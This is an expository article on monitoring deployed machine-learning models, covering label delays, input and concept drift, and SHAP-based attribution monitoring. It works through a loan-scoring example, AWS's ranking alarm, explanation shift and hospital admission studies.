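# Explainable AI dashboards and user feedback in the monitoring of deployed models

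## What is monitored after deployment, and what explanations add

Model monitoring means collecting and analysing data from a machine-learning model after its release to check whether it still works as intended. A machine-learning model is a function fitted to past examples. It takes inputs, such as an applicant's income and debts, and returns an output, such as the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay a loan. The fit holds for the period and population that the examples came from. Both can change after release without triggering an error message, so a team that checks only whether the server is running can miss a failing model for months.

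Teams usually follow these measurements on a dashboard, a page of charts. An explanation dashboard adds charts of which inputs drive the model's outputs. User feedback is collected separately and consists of ratings, complaints and corrections from people who work with the outputs or are affected by them. Monitoring methods have had little formal testing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, and only nine report one in live production.

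### A loan model's first year

Suppose a bank launches a model in January to score applications for three-year personal loans. The score is the estimated probability that the borrower will default, which the bank defines as falling 90 days behind on payments within two years. The model owner is the bank's risk-modelling team, which can change, retrain or withdraw the model. The user is the loan officer, who sees the score next to the application and makes the decision. The applicant is an affected person, who is subject to the decision and usually doesn't know about the score.

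The officer may notice that scores for self-employed applicants have looked odd since the spring, and the applicant may know that the income on file is wrong. The owner can see every score at once but little of the information behind them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, accordingly treats user feedback as a source of business insight for later development. It also recommends clear accountability for each activity from development through monitoring. The guidance is non-binding and excludes generative and agentic AI.

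It also describes "outcomes analysis", the comparison of a model's outputs with what really happened. The loan model's owner has to wait to make that comparison, because the ground-truth label for a loan is whether the borrower defaulted. A borrower who signs in January and owes the first payment in February cannot be 90 days behind before May, and the bank cannot count the loan as good until the two years are over. In December of the first year, the owner therefore has final labels only for people who defaulted early. An accuracy figure computed from those loans would be worthless, because a model that predicted default for every applicant would score 100%.

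Delays of this size are normal. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives delays of 12 to 36 months in consumer credit and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives months to years for insurance claims and possibly years for outcomes in clinical prediction.

Some labels never become available. Mougan Navarro (2025) points out in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that a lender can observe repayment only among people who got a loan. If the model wrongly rejects a whole group of reliable borrowers, the mistake will not appear in the repayment records. Kozodoi (2024) tried two remedies in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. Inferring labels for some of the rejected applicants helped only modestly. Correcting the evaluation for the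 missing applicants was more promising, and the results suggested that a lender using this correction to choose acceptance rates would increase profit by about eight percent.

Even a label that arrives on time is a proxy for what the model is meant to predict. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) call default an operational proxy for credit risk rather than a direct measure of creditworthiness. For example, a borrower who keeps up payments by borrowing from relatives is still labeled a success.

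### Covariate drift and concept drift

While the labels are missing, the owner can still compare live data with reference data, usually the training or validation data. What the owner can learn from this comparison depends on what has changed.

Covariate drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs. Suppose the bank starts advertising to recent graduates in April, and the share of applicants under 30 rises from 20% to 40%. If only the inputs' distribution has changed, a 25-year-old with a given income and debts is as likely to repay as before. The model may still do worse overall, because it had few applicants that age to learn from.

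Finance teams commonly measure this kind of change with the population stability index. They sort the values of an input into bins and compare the share $r_b$ of the reference data in each bin with the share $a_b$ of the live data:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (a_b - r_b)\,\ln\frac{a_b}{r_b}$$

For the two age groups here, the sum is 0.2 × ln 2 + (−0.2) × ln 0.75, or about 0.196. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* gives 0.2 as the usual threshold for a significant shift, so a doubling in the share of young applicants would narrowly fail to raise an alarm. The threshold is a convention about how far a distribution has moved, and doesn't measure how well the model performs on the additional young applicants.

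Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, if energy prices jump in September, applicants might report the same incomes and debts as in August, but households with those figures now default more often. The inputs and scores still look normal, but the scores underestimate the risk of default.

Monitors that work without labels cannot detect a change that affects only the labels. Solozobov tested four monitors on 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club, covering 11 years. They tracked the distribution of the inputs, the distribution of the scores, and two measures of the model's confidence. Artificial changes to the inputs affected the monitors strongly, raising the stability index by up to 1.84 for inputs and up to 0.92 for scores. Changing only the labels had no effect on any monitor in any time window. This result was guaranteed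 because none of the four calculations uses a label, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the structure of the method.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) provides a less stylised case. It simulated gradual change around a mental-health classifier with 22 inputs. Precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no label-free monitor gave a reliable signal. A detector that used labels fired soon after the decline began when labels arrived instantly. With a one-week delay, it lagged by several simulation steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not fire before the simulation ended.

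Real data seldom show which kind of drift is present. In the LendingClub data that Shoeibi and colleagues studied, 15.6% of the loans made in 2013 ended in default, against 23.3% of those made in 2016. The rise could be concept drift, or it could come from a skewed sample of 2016 loans, because the public file contains only loans that had already reached a final status. The bank's December labels are skewed for much the same reason. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the file is not enough to determine the cause.

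### The panels of a dashboard

A typical dashboard for the loan model would have five panels.

| Panel | What it charts | What the owner wants to know | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service health | Response times, errors, running costs | Is the system up and answering? | No |
| Input drift | Each input's distribution against reference data | Are these still the kind of applicants found in the training data? | No |
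| Output drift | Distribution of scores, share of high-risk scores | Have the scores moved? | No |
| Performance | Scores against real outcomes | Were the scores right? | Yes |
| Attributions | Each input's contribution to the scores | Which inputs drive the scores now? | No |

Service health and input drift are among the monitored properties that Naveed and colleagues found most often in their 94 sources. Changes in attributions appear much less often, and concept drift appears least often, in two sources.

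The performance panel needs more than one metric even when the labels are in, because a model's calibration can worsen while its ranking quality stays the same. Ranking quality is often measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer (0.5 is chance). Shoeibi and colleagues trained models on loans from 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. The AUROC of their best model was 0.652 on held-out 2013 loans and 0.659 on the later ones, but the predicted default rates for the later loans were off by seven to eight percentage points on average. Shifting all the scores by a single constant, on the log-odds scale, cut this error to between 0.5 and 3 points. The constant was calculated from the 2016 outcomes, so the shift helps diagnose the error afterwards but would not have been available in 2016. A lender who used the model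 only to rank applicants would have been little affected, but one who set interest rates from the probabilities would have charged too little.

The attribution panel is useful when the other label-free panels leave the owner with too many possible causes. Suppose that in June the average score has risen from 0.20 to 0.26 and eleven inputs have drifted slightly. The drift charts show the size of each shift, but a large shift is harmless to the model if the input barely affects the score, and a small shift in a heavily weighted input may account for most of the rise. Attributions measure each input's effect on the score, so the owner can rank the inputs by that effect. The owner can also set alarms on the attributions.

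### How an attribution is computed

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each input contributed to one prediction. A widely used version uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players in a game. Here the players are the inputs, and the proceeds are the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

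Let $N$ be the set of all $p$ inputs, and let $v(T)$ be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the subset $T$ are known. The Shapley value of input $j$ is

$$S_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the score when input $j$ joins the inputs in $T$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in $T$ come before $j$. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score when $j$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the inputs can be revealed one at a time.

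A simple example of the calculation uses two inputs, income and debt. The baseline score is 0.20, the average over all applicants. For one applicant, the expected score is 0.35 with only income known, 0.30 with only debt known, and 0.60 with both known.

- Income first: the score moves from 0.20 to 0.35, a change of 0.15. Income second: from 0.30 to 0.60, a change of 0.30. The average is **0.225**.
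- Debt first: from 0.20 to 0.30, a change of 0.10. Debt second: from 0.35 to 0.60, a change of 0.25. The average is **0.175**.

The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between the baseline of 0.20 and the score of 0.60. For any number of inputs, the values add up to the difference between the baseline and the score. An attribution of this kind, applied to a model's prediction, is called a SHAP value.

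Of the 0.40 increase in the score, low income alone accounts for 0.15 and high debt alone for 0.10. The remaining 0.15 appears only when the two occur together, and the formula splits it evenly, adding 0.075 to each. The even split is a reasonable convention, but someone who sees only "income: 0.225" on a chart cannot tell how much of it depends on the debt.

Calculating a prediction with "only income known" involves a second choice. The model cannot run with a missing input, so the software has to average over possible debts. Mougan Navarro describes two ways to do so. The interventional way draws debts from the whole reference population, whatever the applicant's income, so it may give the model combinations of income and debt that hardly exist. The observational way draws debts from people with the same income. This respects the correlations in the data, but it can give credit to an input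 the model never uses because that input is correlated with one it does use. The two methods can give different attributions for the same applicant and model. If an owner switches between them or changes the reference data, the chart will change even though the model has not.

Computation time also matters for a live system. An exact calculation of Shapley values covers every subset of the inputs, and twenty inputs have more than a million subsets. For models built from decision trees, a method called TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to compute the values efficiently.

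Two limits follow from the formula. First, an attribution of 0.225 to income describes the model's arithmetic and is not evidence that low income causes default. Second, the calculation uses the model and the inputs but no labels, so in September, with the same mix of applicants and an unchanged model, the attribution panel stays as flat as the others while defaults accumulate.

### One prediction and many

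The worked example is a local explanation, which means it concerns one applicant. A loan officer might use it to check a surprising score, and an applicant might use it to find out that the bank has the wrong income on file. The owner handles thousands of applications a month and needs a global explanation, which summarises many local ones. The most common summary is the average size of each input's attributions, ignoring the sign. Otherwise, opposite effects would cancel. If income adds 0.225 to one applicant's score and takes 0.225 off another's, the plain average is zero, even though income strongly affected both scores.

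An average over all applicants can hide a change in a small group. Suppose self-employed people make up 5% of applicants and a faulty data feed doubles the size of their income attributions. If those attributions were average in size before, the global figure rises by only 5%, which is easy to mistake for noise. Separate charts for each group would show the doubling. A loan officer's report of a single local explanation that makes no sense might also reveal the problem.

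### The whole loop

When an application comes in, the model returns a score, and the software computes the attributions and stores them with the inputs. A scheduled job compares recent records with the reference data and sends an alert if a measure crosses its threshold. An analyst on the owner's team opens the dashboard and tries to work out whether the cause is the advertising campaign, a broken data feed or a real change in how people repay. Officers and applicants also send feedback, through anything from a comment box to a formal appeal. The owner may then leave the model alone, repair an input, recalibrate the scores, retrain the model or withdraw it, and the process repeats with the next version's predictions. In the systems that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people do most of the dashboard reading and the search for causes.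 Tracing a fault to its source was also the most common difficulty, appearing in 31 of the sources.

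## Detecting and diagnosing change with feature attributions

To set an alarm on attributions, the owner has to choose how to compare live attributions with reference ones. The comparison can be coarse, such as checking which inputs matter most, or it can cover the whole distribution of attributions. Coarse checks are easier to explain to a risk committee, but they miss more changes.

### Amazon's ranking alarm

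SageMaker, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for building and running models, provides one well-documented coarse check. Its Clarify service computes the SHAP values, and its Model Monitor service schedules the comparison and sends the alert. AWS launched Model Monitor in December 2019 and added attribution monitoring a year later, according to *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022).

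The alarm checks for attribution drift, a change in the overall importance or ranking of the inputs. Clarify computes SHAP values on the reference data and combines them into one importance score per input, for example by averaging their absolute values. Model Monitor stores the live inputs and outputs in hourly batches, and Clarify repeats the calculation on the live data. The system then ranks the inputs by importance in each dataset and compares the two rankings.

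For the comparison it uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that search-engine researchers developed to check whether the most relevant results appear near the top of a list. Let $a(f)$ be the importance of input $f$ in the reference data. Let $f_1, \dots, f_m$ be the inputs in their reference order and $f'_1, \dots, f'_m$ the same inputs in their live order. Then

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

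First place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.50, and lower positions progressively less. The numerator is the sum of each input's reference importance multiplied by the weight of its live position. The denominator is the highest value the numerator can take, so an unchanged order scores 1. Nigenda and colleagues chose this measure because it penalises a fall from the top more than an equal fall by an input that already had little importance. Model Monitor sends an alert when the score is below 0.90.

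AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* works through a hypothetical model for college admissions with three inputs.

| Input | Importance in training data | Importance in live data |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade point average (GPA) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The live order is class rank, GPA, SAT, the reverse of the reference order. The numerator is 0.05 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.63 + 0.70 × 0.50, or about 0.715. The denominator is 0.70 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 1.040. The score is 0.69, and the owner gets an alert.

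### Changes that leave the ranking score high

Three inputs have only six possible orders, so it is easy to list what the alarm would do in every case.

| Live order | NDCG | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, GPA, class rank (unchanged) | 1.00 | No |
| SAT, class rank, GPA | 0.94 | No |
| GPA, SAT, class rank | 0.93 | No |
| GPA, class rank, SAT | 0.85 | Yes |
| Class rank, SAT, GPA | 0.71 | Yes |
| Class rank, GPA, SAT | 0.69 | Yes |

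If grades overtake test scores as the main driver of admissions decisions, the monitoring score is 0.93, which does not trigger an alert, even though an admissions office would probably consider that a large change.

The formula also uses the live importance scores only to sort the features. Suppose the live values were 0.42 for SAT, 0.41 for GPA and 0.40 for class rank. Class rank would be eight times as important as in training, and SAT would have lost 40% of its importance, but the order would be unchanged, so the score would still be a perfect 1.00. It would also be 1.00 if every attribution doubled.

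The score can also miss a broken data feed when a model has many inputs. For example, a model might have ten inputs with a reference importance of 0.10 each and an eleventh with almost none, such as a flag for missing income that was rarely set in the training data. If a feed breaks, the flag may climb to second place in the live ranking. Because its reference importance is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the numerator wherever it ranks, and the score falls only because nine other inputs each move down one place. The score is then 0.92, which triggers no alert, even though an input that was irrelevant in training and important in production is a typical sign of a broken feed.

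A stricter threshold would catch some of these cases but would also raise more alerts about harmless reshuffling. Nigenda and colleagues tested Model Monitor's bias alarm on a public dataset of census incomes. With about 200 records, it was right more than 80% of the time when bias was either high or absent, and with about 2,000 it was almost always right. They report no comparable test of the attribution alarm or its 0.90 threshold, so that alarm's rates of missed and false alarms are unknown. Owners who use it should at least chart the importance scores themselves next to the NDCG.

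AWS closed Clarify and Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using both, but AWS plans no new features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends that owners call the open-source SHAP library directly, as Clarify did internally, and log the results in MLflow, a tool for tracking models and their versions. To replace the alarms, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* suggests seven open-source monitoring packages. Most of them cover drift in data or model quality, and the others cover language models and hardware use.

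AWS describes this combination as supporting attribution drift detection, but none of the seven packages lists such detection as a function. The packages have default thresholds for other alarms. One alerts the owner when more than 30% of the inputs have drifted, and another when the AUROC falls below 0.75. They have no default for attributions, so an owner who wants the old ranking alarm has to write it. This takes a few lines of code, and the owner can choose a better comparison when writing them.

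### Explanation shift

A ranking reduces thousands of attributions to one position per input. An alternative is to compare all the attributions at once. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed a way to do this, which Mougan Navarro later developed further. Write $\mathcal{S}(f,x)$ for the list of attributions that explains model $f$'s prediction for case $x$. Explanation shift has occurred if these lists follow a different distribution in the live data than in the reference data:

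$$\mathcal{S}(f, D^{\text{live}}) \not\sim \mathcal{S}(f, D^{\text{ref}})$$

The owner tests for it by training a second, much simpler model to predict which dataset an explanation came from. For the bank's loan model, the team would compute attributions for a few thousand applications held back from training and mark them 0, then compute attributions for this month's applications and mark them 1. It would train a classifier, such as a logistic regression, on part of this combined dataset and test it on the rest. The test needs no ground-truth labels, because the classifier's only inputs are the attributions and the marks don't depend on who repaid.

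The result is the classifier's AUC (also called AUROC). A value near 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish live explanations from reference ones, and a value near 1 means it almost always can. The reference explanations must come from held-out data because a model often behaves differently on its training data, and the classifier could detect that difference instead of a real change.

SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so if the baseline is fixed, two applicants with different scores must differ in at least one attribution. Likewise, if the distribution of scores in a population has changed, the distribution of attributions must have changed too. A perfect test for explanation shift would therefore catch every change in the distribution of scores. This guarantee is lost if the software recalculates the baseline from each month's applications, because all scores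 and the baseline could then rise by 0.06 while the attributions stayed the same.

The converse is false, and Mougan and colleagues give a counterexample. A model adds two inputs, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. In the reference data, $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is uniform between 1 and 2. In the live data, the two inputs have swapped ranges. The predictions have the same triangular distribution before and after, running from 1 to 3 with a peak at 2, so a chart of the scores over time would show no change. (Mougan Navarro's thesis calls the distribution uniform, an error that doesn't affect the argument.)

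The attributions, however, have changed substantially. For this model they are $x_1 - 0.5$ and $x_2 - 1.5$, the distances of the inputs from their reference averages. Both lie between −0.5 and 0.5 in the reference data. In the live data, the attribution of $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and that of $x_2$ between −1.5 and −0.5. The two changes cancel in the sum. A classifier could separate the old explanations from the new ones perfectly. Amazon's ranking alarm would not go off, because the two inputs have equal average absolute importance both before the change (0.25 each) and after it (1.00 each).

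It is less clear whether an alarm is useful here. In the example, the correct answer is still the sum of the two inputs plus some noise, so the model is as accurate as before. Explanation shift shows that the model is handling a different kind of case, but the owner still has to check whether it handles those cases well.

### What the attributions add to an input test

An ordinary input-drift chart would also have caught the change in the example, since each input's range changed. Attributions are more useful when the relationship between inputs changes. Mougan Navarro trained a tree-based model to predict the product of two inputs that were uncorrelated in the reference data, then gave the inputs a correlation of 0.2. Each input's own distribution stayed the same, and a standard statistical test on 50,000 samples found no difference in either (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on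 the attributions did find a difference, with p-values below $10^{-147}$.

When both inputs average zero, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the product, so the Shapley formula gives each input half of it, $x_1x_2/2$. The average of $x_1x_2$ is the correlation here because both inputs have a variance of 1. When the correlation rises from 0 to 0.2, the average attribution of each input therefore rises from 0 to 0.1. The average prediction rises from 0 to 0.2, so a chart of the scores would also have shown this change, but the attributions also show which inputs are involved.

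Attributions can also prevent false alarms. In another experiment in the thesis, the model had a third input that was random noise, unrelated to the correct answer. Shifting that input by one standard deviation triggered the input test but did not change the attributions.

For some models, though, the attributions add little. If a model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the interventional attribution of each input is its weight times the difference between the input and its average. A classifier given those attributions has the same information as one given the inputs, except for inputs with a weight of zero.

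### How closely the detector tracks a change

Mougan Navarro compared the detector with seven other monitors, including Amazon's NDCG. One experiment used artificial data and slowly raised the correlation between two inputs. In another, the model learned to predict income from the US census records of white people only, and the live data contained a growing share of Black people. Race was not one of the model's inputs. Each monitor's score is the correlation between its reading and the size of the change, so a monitor whose reading rises steadily as the change grows scores close to 1.

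| Monitor | Artificial data | Census, logistic regression | Census, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ranking of attributions (NDCG) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Inputs, one at a time (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, using a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions (Wasserstein distance) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
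| Predictions, using a classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Model's uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution has to move to match another.

The comparison with NDCG is the clearest result. The census population changed gradually, but a feature ranking changes in jumps and then stops changing, and in some runs NDCG levelled off long before the share of new people did. A model owner who already computes attributions loses a lot of information by reducing them to a ranking.

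The case against simpler monitors is weaker. On the census data, testing the inputs one at a time did as well as explanation shift, and it requires no attributions. On the artificial data, the distance between old and new predictions scored 0.97, against 0.99 for explanation shift. The input classifier scored only 0.18 there, probably in part because Mougan Navarro used logistic regression as the detector. Logistic regression separates two groups mainly by their averages, and changing the correlation moves the averages of the attributions but not those of the inputs. A more flexible classifier might have found the change in the inputs as well.

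None of these scores measures whether the model got worse. The experiments varied the size of a shift and checked that the monitor's score changed with it. Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot predict a loss of performance without further assumptions, and that it cannot detect concept drift. A model can fail while its attributions stay stable. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) criticize attribution monitoring more broadly. They argue that nobody has established when a change in attributions reliably signals a drop in accuracy, and that the change itself does not explain the drop.

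### From an alarm to a suspect

Suppose the detector's AUC for the bank's June applications is 0.80. The analyst can first examine the detector itself. If it is a logistic regression, it has one coefficient per attribution, and if the attributions are on comparable scales, the largest coefficients belong to the inputs whose attributions changed most distinctively.

Mougan and colleagues tried this on census data. They trained a model on Californians surveyed in 2014 to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes, then compared its explanations for that group with its explanations for the 2018 populations of each state and Puerto Rico. California in 2018 was closest to the 2014 reference, and Puerto Rico was furthest away. Citizenship status contributed most to Puerto Rico's distance. This is a sensible lead for an analyst, since citizenship means something different for a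 population born almost entirely in a US territory than for California's. An analyst could miss it in a list of a dozen or so drifted inputs.

For a rise in the average score, there is an even simpler calculation. The analyst averages each input's attributions with their signs, in contrast to the absolute sizes used for importance. If the baseline is the average reference score, these signed averages add up exactly to the change in the average score. In June, the loan model's average had risen from 0.20 to 0.26. The split might look like this:

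| Input | Average signed attribution in June |
|---|---|
| Income | +0.045 |
| Debt | +0.020 |
| The other nine inputs together | −0.005 |
| **Total** | **+0.060** |

The analyst would start with income, perhaps by checking whether the feed has begun to send net income instead of gross. If the feed is fine, the analyst would next look at the applicant pool, specifically the spring campaign aimed at recent graduates. The table accounts for how the scores moved, but it doesn't show whether the new scores are wrong, because graduates with low incomes may really default more often.

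### Estimating which shift did the damage

Decker and colleagues tried to answer that harder question without labels. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), first estimates how much the model's errors have grown and then divides the increase among the inputs that shifted.

The method first matches each live case with a reference case, using optimal transport to find the set of matches with the smallest total distance between paired cases. The reference case serves as an estimate of what the live case would have looked like before the shift. Because the reference data is labelled, the method can assign each live case the label of its match. It can then estimate the loss for each live case, a measure of how wrong the model's prediction is.

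The next step uses the Shapley formula again, with a different quantity. For any group of inputs $K$, the software keeps the live values of the inputs in $K$, restores the partner's values for all the others, and computes the loss:

$$v(K) = L\bigl(f(\text{live values in } K,\ \text{restored values elsewhere}),\ \text{borrowed label}\bigr)$$

Suppose a loan applicant's income and debt both differ from the partner's. The loss is 0.10 with both values restored, 0.60 with only the live income, 0.15 with only the live debt, and 0.75 with both live values. The shift in income adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, an average of 0.55. The shift in debt adds 0.05 or 0.15, an average of 0.10. Together they account for the whole increase of 0.65, and because income accounts for most of it, the analyst knows to look there first.

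The accuracy of the estimate depends on the borrowed labels. Decker and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the possible labels differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between a case before the shift and the same case after it, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimated average loss is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. The assumption that these probabilities change little is reasonable for a camera with a dirty lens, because specks on a picture of a 4 don't change which digit it shows. It is also reasonable for a broken income feed, which changes the record but not the borrower. It is much less reasonable for the graduates, since a 23-year-old applicant may have no close match in the reference data and would then get the label of someone in a different situation. If energy prices have changed how people with the same income repay, the borrowed labels are out of date.

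A variant of XPE avoids borrowed labels, and the assumption they require, by replacing the loss with the model's uncertainty. It assumes that a model usually becomes less certain when its performance drops, so it will miss a model that is confidently wrong.

Decker and colleagues tested XPE's faithfulness under shift, meaning whether it attributes a drop in model performance to the right inputs. They restored groups of shifted inputs to their original values, measured how much the model's performance recovered, and calculated the correlation between that recovery and XPE's attributions. They ran the test on four image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, organ scans and chest X-rays), each with eight kinds of artificial damage such as fog, specks and zigzag lines.

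XPE's correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.82, highest for local damage like specks and lines and lowest for fog on chest X-rays. The most relevant baseline for dashboards measures how much each input's attribution changed between matched cases, which is close to what attribution alarms do. Outside the digits, this baseline's correlations never exceeded 0.12, and many were practically zero. So the pixels whose attributions changed most were usually not the ones where the damage hurt the model. This suggests that an analyst should not treat the input with the largest attribution change as the cause of a fall in accuracy, though it does not prove that an attribution alarm will fail to fire when it should.

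A second test checked whether the diagnosis was useful in practice. The researchers removed the 5% of pixels that XPE identified as contributing most to the performance drop, retrained the model, and measured how much of the drop remained. It was 20% for clothing and 37% for digits, but 96% for chest X-rays, where the diagnosis was therefore of little practical use.

XPE did well at exposing a gap in the training data for speech. Decker and colleagues trained a model to recognise spoken digits using only recordings of men, then applied it to groups with a rising share of women. As that share rose, XPE attributed a growing part of the problem to the frequency range in which male and female voices differ. Attribution differences showed no such trend.

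XPE performed worst on tabular data, which is the kind a bank has. On four tabular datasets, with two types of model each, the researchers deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the column's average. The correlation between XPE's attribution to that column and the true change in loss was between 0.03 and 0.12 in seven of the eight cases, and 0.43 in the eighth. The baselines were mostly worse, but a correlation of 0.05 is of no use to an analyst who has to decide which data feed to repair. For the loan model, XPE would at best be a way to generate hypotheses.

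### Attributing the errors once labels arrive

When the true outcomes are known, the Shapley formula can divide up the actual loss. This idea predates the label-free detectors. It appears in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019; journal version 2020), in which Scott Lundberg and colleagues introduced the fast SHAP method for decision trees. One of its datasets, drawn from a hospital's electronic records, had 147,000 procedures and 2,185 inputs, and the task was to predict how long an upcoming procedure would take. Mougan and colleagues credit Lundberg's team with the first use of explanations to detect changes in a model, specifically to find possible bugs in the data pipeline.

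The loan applicant from the earlier calculation shows how attributing a prediction differs from attributing a loss. Low income contributed 0.225 to the applicant's score and high debt contributed 0.175, whether or not the applicant later defaults. To attribute the loss, we take the squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment, and calculate it at each step as the inputs are revealed.

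| | Applicant repays | Applicant defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the baseline score (0.20) | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Loss at the final score (0.60) | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Income's share of the change | +0.176 | −0.274 |
| Debt's share of the change | +0.144 | −0.206 |

If the applicant defaults, knowing the income improved the prediction, and income gets a negative share of the loss. If the applicant repays, knowing the income made the prediction worse. A single case means little, because even a useful input makes some predictions worse. But a useful input should have a clearly negative average share over a month of loans. If income's average share rises towards zero or above, income has stopped being informative, because either the feed has broken or the relation between income and default has changed.

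A chart of these averages can therefore reveal concept drift, which no label-free attribution chart can do. It is far more practical for the hospital than for the bank. The hospital knows a procedure's true duration on the day it ends, so its chart is never more than a day or so behind. The bank's chart of this June's lending would not be complete for two years. That is too late for a warning, but the chart would still help the bank work out what went wrong and decide what the next version should leave out.

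### An emergency department in the first wave of COVID-19

*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) shows weekly attribution charts from the pandemic, which the researchers considered a convenient test case because everybody knows when it began. Using records from Southampton General Hospital in England, they trained a model on 40,309 emergency department visits to predict at triage whether a patient would be admitted. They then tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the first national lockdown and 4,726 from the weeks after it started. The study was retrospective, and the model never ran live in the department.

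The raw attributions were not comparable from week to week, because a much larger share of patients needed admission in spring 2020 and the attributions grew overall. Duckworth and colleagues therefore divided each patient's absolute SHAP values by their total, so that they added up to one, and averaged the resulting shares by week. Like Amazon's ranking, the normalised chart doesn't show a change that enlarges all the attributions in proportion.

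Several features' shares of importance changed in ways that people could interpret. The patient's mode of arrival became more important and stayed so, because fewer people with minor problems were walking in and more of those who came arrived by ambulance. Respiration rate also gained importance around the start of the lockdown. The recorded reason for the visit lost importance because the field had become less informative. The hospital's software initially had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered vague descriptions such as "unwell adult", while the more specific details ended up in another field. The model's owner can act on this diagnosis by changing the form or retraining with the new category. A chart of the AUROC alone would not have shown the cause.

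The model's AUROC fell from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 after it. Patients' behaviour had already changed in the first weeks of the pandemic, before the weekly AUROC dropped measurably, and Duckworth and colleagues suggest that attribution charts could trigger retraining before performance suffers. The evidence for this is thin. The hospital's simple counts of visits, ages and arrival modes shifted just as visibly, and the study set no alarm threshold, so its false alarms can't be counted. An alarm on respiration rate might well have gone off in December 2019, when that input's importance peaked, probably because of seasonal flu. The alert would have interested people planning beds for flu patients, but the model was working normally, so for those maintaining it the alarm would have been false.

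*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a much longer study from Western Australia, shows why the choice of performance measure matters when an owner judges such alarms. The researchers trained a similar model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and applied it to 455,496 visits over the next six years. The inputs drifted a great deal. In the same two-sample test used for explanation shift, but applied to inputs, a classifier could tell the old visits from the later ones with an AUROC of 0.70. The stability index for the presenting complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter.

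These changes did not lower the AUROC, which was 0.860 at the start and averaged 0.875 afterwards. But the hospital would use such a model to forecast how many beds it needs, and the average daily error of that forecast rose from almost zero to 7.4 beds. Retraining every six months reduced the error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. A model owner who looked only at the AUROC would have dismissed the drift alarms as false.

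Together, the drift charts and the SHAP values suggested plausible causes. The two inputs that drifted most, the presenting complaint and the time since the patient's last emergency visit, were also the third and fifth most important. Multiplying drift by importance is common practice, but when Decker and colleagues tested it as a baseline, it seldom identified the inputs responsible for the damage to performance. A model can be robust to a large shift in an important input. Williams and colleagues call the overlap a partial explanation, which seems right. They computed the SHAP values once for the whole period, so the study cannot show whether a weekly attribution chart would have given an earlier or clearer signal.

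### The cost of frequent runs

Nigenda and colleagues found that recording the data for a monitor changed processor and memory use by less than 1%. That figure excludes the SHAP calculation, whose computing requirements depend mostly on the type of model.

When the software can only query a model from outside, each attribution requires many predictions. A typical approach samples subsets of the inputs and fills in the missing ones from reference records. With 1,000 subsets and 100 reference records, explaining the model's output for one applicant takes 100,000 predictions. A bank with 3,000 applications a month would need 300 million predictions to explain them all, which would take more than eight hours at 10,000 predictions a second. Explaining a random sample of 100 applicants would take about 17 minutes.

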